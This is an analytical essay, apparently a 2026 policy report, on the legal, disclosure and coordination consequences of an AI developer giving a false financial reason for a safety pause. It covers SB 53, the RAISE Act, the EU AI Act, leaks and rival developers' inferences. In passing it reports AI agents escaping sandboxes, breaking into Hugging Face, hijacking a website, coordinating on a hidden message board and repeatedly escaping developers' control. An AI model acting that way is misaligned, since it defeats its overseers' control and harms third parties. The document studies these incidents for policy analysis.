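A developer that gives a false reason for a pause may also break AI safety laws, which apply whether or not its shares are listed. California has such a law in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union can fine developers that mislead its regulators. None of these laws clearly prohibits a purely financial explanation. Their main effect may be to require developers to write down, and sometimes hand over, information that could contradict that explanation.

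### What California forbids

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prohibits developers from misleading people in any material way about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

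The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

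A large developer that breaks the rule on statements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The California Legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception when it amended the bill. The maximum penalty for one violation is about an eighth of the $8.5 million that the hypothetical company saves on electricity, so it would be a weak deterrent.

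Enforcement has been uncertain too. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) covered an early accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with a new coding model, which the company denied. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Does a financial reason concern catastrophic risk?

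Statement A ("We postponed only to keep spending in line with returns") does not mention risk, so the company would argue that SB 53 does not apply to it. The attorney general could reply that postponing the run was a way of managing catastrophic risk, and that giving a false reason for it was a false statement about how the company managed that risk. The word "only" supports the attorney general's argument, as does the law's requirement that courts interpret it liberally. The attorney general's reading seems better, but a judge could reasonably find it a stretch to treat a statement about spending as one about catastrophic risk.

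The argument also depends on whether the evaluators' findings concern a catastrophic risk. An attempt by the model to take over a simulated power grid probably would, but dangerous medical advice to individual users probably would not, even though it might have given the company an excellent reason to pause.

Another difficulty is that the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold, and the hypothetical training run has not started. If the evaluators tested the company's current frontier model, statement A conceals a risk posed by that model. If they tested a small prototype, the company could say that the result did not concern any of its frontier models.

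The attorney general would have a stronger case if the company's own framework required the pause. The pause would then be an act of compliance, and the company would be denying that by saying "only". The law's wording covers companies that hide their compliance as well as those that exaggerate it, though legislators were presumably worried about exaggeration. If the company also announced that none of its models had reached a danger threshold, that statement would be false.

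Fewer frameworks may now contain such a requirement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute safety index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, but the law does not mention the decision to start a training run.

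Statement B ("The postponement will lower spending this quarter") is accurate, so the attorney general would have to show that it misleads people about risk by implication, which would be hard to show from a remark about spending. Statement C ("The run will start later") is legally safe because SB 53 does not require a developer to explain a delay. Of the four statements, only D, which gives the safety concern first, plainly falls under the law. It would violate the law if the company knowingly made a catastrophic risk sound minor.

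So a company that talks about danger takes on a legal risk that a silent company avoids. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban therefore gives companies an incentive not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception answers much of this objection, because a company that describes its concern honestly and carefully has little to fear, though a cautious lawyer might still recommend C.

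### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary). The amendment set the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's attorney general enforces the law, and private individuals cannot sue under it (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The Act would not yet be in effect if a company gave a false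 reason in December 2026, but it would be if the company repeated that reason on an earnings call in February 2027.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An alarming test result harms nobody, so the company would not normally have to report it as an incident.

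However, the Commission can formally ask the company for information about the delay, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. It may also know about a large run before the run starts, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold.

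US federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft House bill in June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers. Neither had become law by early December. If either did, it would override SB 53 wherever the two conflicted, but it would not affect the federal rule against securities fraud.

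California has been adding to its AI rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors in September, though one gives the state until 2029 to set up its register of auditors (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The same month, he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory standards.

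### What a developer must report

Incident reports are unlikely to expose the reason for a pause. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but most kinds of incident it covers require actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke this. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, and an official from the emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". If an attack on another company was not reportable, an alarming test result almost certainly isn't.

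Two other reports are more of a problem for the company. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which large developers must send to the same office, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. If the evaluation formed part of such an assessment, a state office could soon have a document that gives a very different impression from the company's public statement.

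The second report is public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the model's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A company that pauses, fixes the problem and then releases the model may therefore have to disclose the finding itself. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it cannot redact a finding just because it contradicts the financial reason the company gave earlier. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

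### Employees who know the reason

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the evaluators in the hypothetical case. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

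In this case the second ground would be more useful, because it is hard to argue that a company endangers the public by not training a model. An evaluator would instead have to report the false explanation as a violation. That depends on whether statement A concerns catastrophic risk, which is uncertain.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses the chief executive of wrongdoing need not be shared with the chief executive. The directors could therefore learn of the false explanation and would then have to decide whether to correct it.

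SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaints that late amendments weakened the law. The finance and communications staff who helped write statement A would probably not qualify, although an older California law protects employees generally when they report legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

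A listed company faces a greater risk, because federal law protects any employee who reports securities fraud, whether a junior accountant or a safety researcher. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. If the company paid $50 million over its false explanation, an employee whose information led to the case could receive between $5 million and $15 million.

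### Leaks

Employees do talk to the press about internal safety concerns, evidently even while the models are still secret. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. The report does not show that employees would leak a particular test result or the reason for a particular decision, which would be easier to trace back to them.

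Specific incidents also become public, though sometimes slowly. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. The incident stayed out of the news for at least three months, twice as long as the hypothetical pause. But KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

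A secret might outlast the pause but still come out while it can cause trouble. Suppose 40 people know about the evaluation, and each has the same small chance, *p*, of revealing it in any month. If they act independently, the probability that it comes out within *t* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(40*t*). The inputs are made up. The last column uses five years because investors generally have up to that long after a false statement to sue for fraud.

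| Chance that each person reveals it in a month | Out within six weeks | Out within a year | Out within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 38% | 91% |
| 1% | 45% | 99% | Over 99% |

Employees do not act independently. A loyal team may keep quiet for years, while one angry resignation may encourage several others to speak. The chance that someone talks also falls once the evaluation is no longer news. But statement A gives employees a new reason to talk, since some who would keep a worrying result confidential may object to a public lie about it.

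### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both now have outside evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic committed to this voluntarily, and Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators across the industry. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

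If the hypothetical company had similar arrangements, the evaluators might well see the alarming result. They would not necessarily know why the chief executive postponed the run, and they might not think explanations to investors were their concern. But a report that dated the result to the week of the postponement would let readers infer that the result had prompted it. The company could try to remove the date or ask the evaluators to publish later, and a delay of a few months would outlast a six-week pause.

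An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how an evaluator's terms can limit what it finds. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published a report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An evaluator working under similar terms could describe a dangerous model in detail without asking what the company's leaders did about it.

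### Subpoenas and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta may therefore be able to challenge misleading statements about safety without relying on a penalty under SB 53.

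The complaint is also evidence that documents emerge slowly. Bonta says OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But the complaint made public OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company's private statements to a regulator can therefore appear in a court filing a few weeks later.

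The reason for a pause could also come out in a lawsuit about something else. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition over similar loss-of-control incidents. In an earlier case, subscribers' lawyers allege that four developers agreed to slow down together (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A central question in that case would be why each company slowed down. A developer sued this way might even want to produce its alarming evaluation as proof that it decided alone.

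Courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and many cases settle before anyone sees them. These lawsuits are therefore less certain to expose the real reason than an employee with a grievance, but they produce better evidence. An employee may be able to describe the evaluation, but a court can order the company to hand over the chief executive's messages about it.

### What the company would have to hide

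The evaluation alone would not disprove statement A, since developers often get worrying test results and large projects often start late. The company would have to keep anyone from connecting the result with the timing of the decision and the chief executive's response. It would also have to hide the finance team's forecasts if they showed that the pause would save almost nothing.

Concealing the safety reason would be difficult for one person. The chief executive could ask the evaluators to call the delay a budget matter, leave the evaluation out of the board papers, or have the finance chief write a memo after the decision arguing for cost cuts. But the evaluators would know the description was wrong, and the memo's file would probably show its creation date. Anyone who falsified or destroyed records to obstruct a federal investigation would risk up to 20 years in prison.

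These efforts would make a fraud claim easier to prove. A chief executive who gave the wrong reason on an earnings call might claim to have spoken carelessly, but this would be much harder to claim if they had also told staff to stick to the budget story, because the instruction shows they knew there was another reason. A company that had said only "The run will start later" could ask its staff to keep the evaluation confidential without asking them to lie.

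## What rival developers learn from the reason given

Suppose the hypothetical company keeps the alarming evaluation secret. Rival developers see only that a training run is six weeks late, and hear that the company wants to keep spending in line with returns. They will probably decide that the delay has nothing to do with them. Frontier developers build similar models in similar ways, so if rivals knew about the evaluation, they might test their own models for the same problem, and some might pause too.

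The details of a safety problem can matter more to rivals than the pause. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Many people became far more alarmed when this came out. A competitor that had heard only that OpenAI was postponing some training would have had no reason to look for a message board in its own systems.

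### A rival that stops at 20%

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the reason. A rival developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it continues, it gains 10 if the models are safe and loses 40 if they are not. If it stops, it gets 0. (The unit could be billions of dollars.) With a probability of danger *p*, continuing is worth

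10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50*p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below 20%. At 10% it is 5, so the rival continues.

Now another developer pauses. Its tests raise an alarm with probability 0.8 if the models are dangerous and 0.1 if they are safe, and it always pauses after an alarm. It also pauses for budget reasons with probability 0.4, whether or not the models are dangerous. To work out what the rival should believe, imagine 1,000 such situations, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

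- Alarms occur in 80 of the dangerous cases and 90 of the safe ones. If the rival knows that the pause followed an alarm, the chance of danger is 80 ÷ 170 = 47%.
- Without an explanation, the rival has to count every pause. The developer carries on only if it has neither an alarm nor a budget problem, which happens in 20 × 0.6 = 12 dangerous cases and 810 × 0.6 = 486 safe ones. It therefore pauses in 88 dangerous cases and 414 safe ones, and the chance of danger is 88 ÷ 502 = 17.5%.
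- If the rival believes that the pause was purely financial, it concludes that there was no alarm. That leaves 20 × 0.4 = 8 dangerous cases and 810 × 0.4 = 324 safe ones, so the chance of danger is 8 ÷ 332 = 2.4%.

| What the rival believes about the pause | Chance of danger | Value of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed a safety alarm | 47% | −13.5 | Stop |
| It had some unknown reason | 17.5% | 1.2 | Continue |
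| It was purely financial | 2.4% | 8.8 | Continue |

The last figure, 2.4%, is lower than the rival's initial 10% because the rival assumes the other developer ran its tests and found nothing. The rival would reach the same figure if the other developer had not paused at all (12 ÷ 498). So if the rival believes statement A, the false financial reason, it learns nothing from the pause and becomes more confident even though there has been an alarm.

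### Changing the numbers

The unexplained pause narrowly fails to stop the rival, and small changes to the assumptions reverse that result. The other two results are less sensitive to such changes.

| Change | Known alarm | Unexplained | Believed to be financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Budget pauses have a 20% chance, not 40% | 47% | 25% | 2.4% |
| False alarms occur in 30% of safe cases, not 10% | 23% | 14% | 3.1% |
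| False alarms occur in 40% of safe cases | 18% | 13% | 3.6% |
| The rival starts at 5% | 30% | 9% | 1.2% |
| The rival starts at 15% | 59% | 25% | 3.8% |
| The rival has had an alarm of its own | 88% | 63% | 16.5% |

An unexplained pause is more informative when the company seldom delays anything for budget reasons. Once the chance of a budget pause drops below about 32%, an unexplained pause is enough to stop this rival. It would also stop a more cautious rival that stood to lose 60 instead of 40, because that rival's threshold for stopping would be 14.3%. But if more than about 36% of safe models set off false alarms, even a sincere safety reason that the rival believes does not stop it.

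The bottom row worries me-too cautious developers most, and it is the worst result for the cover story. A rival whose own tests have raised an alarm starts at 47% and is ready to stop. If it believes that the other developer paused purely for money, it infers that someone else ran similar tests and found nothing. Its estimate falls to 16.5%, and it carries on. (This assumes that the two companies' tests go wrong independently. If both use the same flawed test, each learns less from the other.)

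A sophisticated rival may not take the financial reason at face value. If it thinks companies hide half of all safety alarms behind a financial explanation, its estimate after hearing such an explanation is 11.5%. If it thinks they hide all of them, its estimate is 17.5%, the same as for an unexplained pause. The cover story is therefore at best as informative as saying nothing, and only when nobody believes it, in which case companies with real budget problems can't convince anyone either.

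### Stopping only if the others stop

The discussion so far has assumed that the first developer stays stopped and the rival decides alone. In practice, each developer also has to guess what the others will do. Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if they both stopped. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other does, and continues only for fear that the other will. Both stopping and both continuing are then stable outcomes, and the players need to trust each other enough to reach the better one.

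Which game the developers are in depends on how dangerous they think the models are. Add two assumptions to the example. If both developers continue and the models are safe, they share the market and gain 5 each. If the models are dangerous, the disaster costs each of them 40, even if only one of them continued. At a 47% chance of danger, one developer's payoffs are:

| | The other stops | The other continues |
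|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −18.8 |
| Continue | −13.5 | −16.2 |

This is an assurance game, because each developer's best choice is to copy the other. At 17.5%, it is a prisoner's dilemma: continuing is better for each developer whatever the other does (1.2 against 0, and −2.9 against −7.0), yet both would prefer a joint stop. At 2.4% there is no dilemma, since each developer expects to gain 3.9 if both continue. An honest safety reason can therefore turn a race in which neither developer would stop into one in which both would stop together, while a financial reason, if rivals believe it, makes the race look harmless.

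In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is an assurance-game preference. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition signed by 1,386 people, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

How much trust the developers need also depends on the danger. If the danger is 47%, stopping is worthwhile when there is at least a 16% chance that the other developer will stop too, but if the danger is 25%, that chance must be at least 60%. Coordination is harder with more developers. If a developer gives each of four rivals an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41%.

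### Common knowledge of danger

Two developers can keep racing even when both are alarmed. Suppose each has had a frightening test result and told nobody. Each now thinks the danger is 47%, but assumes that the other still thinks it is 10% and will continue. So both continue, and each takes the other's progress as evidence that this assumption was right.

The developers know the same thing, but it is not common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public statement can make it common knowledge in a way that separate private worries can't. When a chief executive says on an earnings call that an evaluation forced a postponement, every rival learns of the alarm and knows that every other rival has heard it too. If the company says it stopped to save money, rivals will also presumably expect it to restart when it has the money, so they can't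 count on it to wait until the problem is fixed.

*What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), warns that everyone might privately agree that racing ahead is madness, "but nobody wants to be the one who urges caution". The petition partly remedied this by letting employees see how many colleagues at rival companies shared their concern. OpenAI then responded with a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it believed that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

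Amodei published his first essay on pacing on a Saturday morning in September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, and OpenAI echoed its call for guardrails the same day, as *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported.

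These responses are some evidence that an openly stated safety concern encourages rivals to join in. The heads of three competitors probably would not have been so quick to endorse a slowdown that Anthropic attributed to capital discipline. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than postponing a training run. Everyone involved also already knew about the Hugging Face break-in, so Amodei's essay may have added little to what they believed about the danger.

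Amodei also describes a slower way for one company to influence others. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become "much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of its importance. Either way, this only works for practices that candidates have heard of, and they won't know that a company paused for safety if it calls the pause a budget measure.

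One objection is that even an honest pause by a single developer may achieve little. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Anthropic has said that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That seems right if the other developers carry on. But the objection is stronger against a disguised pause, which gives up the same lead without giving the others a safety reason to deliberate about.

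### Those who see money behind the safety talk

All of this assumes that rivals believe a stated safety reason. Many people in 2026 suspected AI companies of the opposite deception, using safety to cover financial motives.

The best-known sceptic was Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Scott (2026), in *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic*, reported that he was pushing back against the two companies' calls for a slowdown, which he described as self-serving. According to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026), he reasoned that both companies were planning to list at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that they talked of an apocalypse to promote their own worth, since a technology that could end the world must be valuable. The headline of 东方财富网's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏？*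 (2026) also attributed to him the claim that the hype was hiding slowing growth.

The second accusation would make a safety pause the reverse of statement A, and academics made a version of it too. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a September article republished from The Conversation, suggested that companies could use a joint safety pause to explain away their models' lack of progress. According to the article, a pause would also give overstretched developers time to recoup what they had spent on existing models. It would benefit them in other ways too, such as by delaying stricter legislation and imposing safety standards that smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, could not afford.

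The plateau theory fits the evidence badly. The companies endorsed a possible pause after what the Axios report *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) calls "awe-inducing displays of new model capabilities", and models have continued to improve since. The commercial benefits are more plausible, but a company can benefit from a pause without having paused for that reason, and the report does not show that any developer paused for commercial reasons.

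Olson found distrust well beyond Burry. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also accepted that the concern was genuine, but objected that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that anyone could read the essay neutrally, expecting people who already trusted Amodei to see responsible leadership and those who thought him a huckster to see "more hucksterdom".

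Rivals can be quite cynical about each other and still learn something from a safety explanation. In the example, suppose that some companies with purely financial reasons for pausing falsely cite safety. If half of them do, the rival counts 84 dangerous cases and 252 safe ones, so its estimate is 25%, which is still enough to stop it. The safety reason fails to stop the rival only if about 79% or more of these companies lie. If all of them do, the estimate falls to 17.5%, the same as for an unexplained pause. Karpf's point is harder to deal with, because someone who has already decided that Amodei is a huckster is in effect assuming this worst case.

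### Could a company fake a safety pause?

The usual answer to such suspicion is that a pause is a costly signal, which is economists' term for an action that is worth taking for someone who is sincere but too expensive for someone who is pretending. Suppose that looking responsible is worth $1 billion to a developer and a pause costs it $2 billion. A developer that sees no danger would lose $1 billion by pausing. One that expects the pause to also avoid $5 billion of harm would gain $4 billion. Rivals who see the pause can then infer that the developer is worried.

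This reasoning fails if the pause is cheap. A developer that saves $1.5 billion by pausing loses only $500 million overall, which is less than the benefit of looking responsible, so it might well fake a safety concern. Burry's suspicion is therefore most reasonable when the pause is long and the company can still cancel spending. It is less reasonable for a six-week delay on machines the company already owns, because the savings are tiny.

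Anthropic's November delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how much a pause sets a developer back. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether the pause might be safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that the company was also moving many researchers to safety work, that it would lose a lot of trust for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose a fake. The first reply seems the strongest, because moving those researchers takes them away from other work whatever the training schedule.

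Critics outside the company thought it had offered too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly understated the setback. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait before using new models in research, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

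These complaints are mostly about how much the measures improve safety, not how much they cost. A delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow the field. Its cost is what makes it a signal to rivals, but it doesn't do much to reduce risk unless that signal works. Lifland wants a much larger step, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown. A pause would not signal seriousness if Beijing attributed it to poor returns.

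### The best case for a financial reason

Rivals may lack an excuse to pause, rather than the information that the argument so far assumes they lack. If a rival's leaders are already frightened of their own model, they don't need to be convinced of the danger. They keep going because pausing would mean admitting that their product is dangerous, after months of assuring customers and governments that everything was under control. Their political opponents would also accuse them either of recklessness or of angling for regulation that suits them.

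If the first developer says it is holding back to control its spending, this rival can do the same without admitting fault. The two companies can stop together without a public row over whose model is more dangerous, and neither has to convince a hostile government. Shareholders may even push for this restraint, though whether it spreads between companies in this way is a separate question. Developers had reason to avoid citing safety in 2026. According to EconoTimes, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the leading developers endorsed a possible pause.

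Giving a financial reason to save face works best when the public believes it but the frightened rival knows the pause was made for safety. If the rival believes the financial reason, its estimate drops from 47% to 16.5%, and it may decide that its own alarm was a fluke. If it realizes the reason could be a cover and treats the pause as unexplained, its estimate rises to 63% instead. If it knows about the other company's alarm, its estimate rises to 88%.

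### The missiles in Turkey

The United States once did something very close to this. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States already had Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, made a private deal with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Under the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023), the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade the island and remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months".

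The US government described the removal of its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, both publicly and to its allies, as "modernization". It replaced the Jupiters, which were obsolete and vulnerable, with patrols by submarines carrying Polaris missiles. It also removed the Jupiters in Italy, which Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed, because removing only the Turkish ones would have been conspicuous. In March 1963 the State Department told its embassies to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. The department didn't want officials to help press photographers, but it advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks because that might create too much mystery.

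Most of the people who carried out the deal did not know about it. The Air Force had orders to dismantle the missiles but did not know the real reason. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, put the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you". McNaughton later insisted in an interview that the operation had nothing to do with the missile crisis. On 25 April 1963, McNamara told Kennedy that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday", a few weeks later than Kennedy had promised (*Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, 1963).

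The secret lasted for years. In 1970 a former Turkish president, İsmet İnönü, told parliament that Turkey had learned of a deal. Historians learned more from declassified papers during the 1970s. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, did not admit until 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal that the Jupiters were part of the agreement. The historian Philip Nash calls the agreement the first deal of the nuclear arms race in which both sides dismantled some operational weapons.

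So a government can give a false account of its own restraint and still get its rival to show restraint too. But the modernization story was meant for audiences other than Moscow. The Soviet leaders knew what they were getting and why, and had begun withdrawing their own missiles because of it. If they had heard only that Washington was updating its forces in the Mediterranean, they would have had no reason to give anything up, and might have seen the new submarines as a threat.

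The cover story was also much better than statement A. The submarines were real and the Jupiters were out of date, so the explanation could have justified the decision by itself. A saving of $8.5 million on electricity can't justify postponing a model. The story still did the United States some harm. Turkey's defence minister worried that his country would lose confidence in its ally, and the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir. Criss's *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* finds that the crisis harmed US relations with Turkey over future security commitments. Shareholders misled by a developer could also sue, which Turkey could not do.

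### Telling rivals privately

To copy this arrangement, a developer would give the public a financial reason and tell its rivals in confidence about the evaluation. It would face several problems that Kennedy and Dobrynin did not have.

The rivals would have to believe the message. A company with competitors close behind would want them to stop, and lying in private is less risky than lying in public, so rivals should expect more lies in private. Moscow could expect to find out whether the missiles had gone, but a rival developer can't easily see whether another company's accelerators are idle or whether it has just moved the training run to another data centre.

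AI developers are better placed in one respect, because the first company could share its test and the rival could run it on its own models. If those models show the same dangerous behaviour, the rival no longer has to take anyone's word for it. This would persuade engineers more than any press release, though the company may not want to give a competitor details of its model's weaknesses. The rival would still have little evidence about whether the first company will stay paused.

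Outside evaluators could carry the message instead. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to one that the other had a serious alarm, if its agreements allowed it. But Olson notes that industry sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic too close for competitors to accept it. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to end up working for the companies they inspect or to be outmatched by those companies' better-paid staff. Governments could also carry the message. Amodei's November essay mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This is closer to what Kennedy and Dobrynin had, although an alarming test result might not count as an incident.

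Private messages also spread knowledge slowly. If the company tells three rivals separately, each knows about the alarm but may not know the others do, so none can be sure the rest will stop. Telling them all in one meeting would fix that, but antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other about their plans, and every extra person in the meeting could leak the real reason.

A listed company would take a risk by sending a competitor a note with the true reason, because the note would show that the chief executive knew the public reason was false. The company also does not need a false reason to inform its rivals. It could tell them about the evaluation and say publicly only that "the run will start later". The rivals would learn just as much, and they could postpone their own runs with the same words. They would lose the excuse, but that matters only if their shareholders or governments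 would not accept a delay without one.

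## Whether financial restraint spreads between companies, and the antitrust risk

If investors reward one developer for holding back, they may ask its rivals why they are still spending so much. Those rivals might then slow down even if they had learned nothing about the danger. The developers would not have to agree that their models are dangerous or wait for a government. This is the strongest argument that a financial reason could help coordination. Something similar may have happened among US airlines and shale oil producers, but customers in both industries accused the companies of running a cartel.

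### What would have to happen

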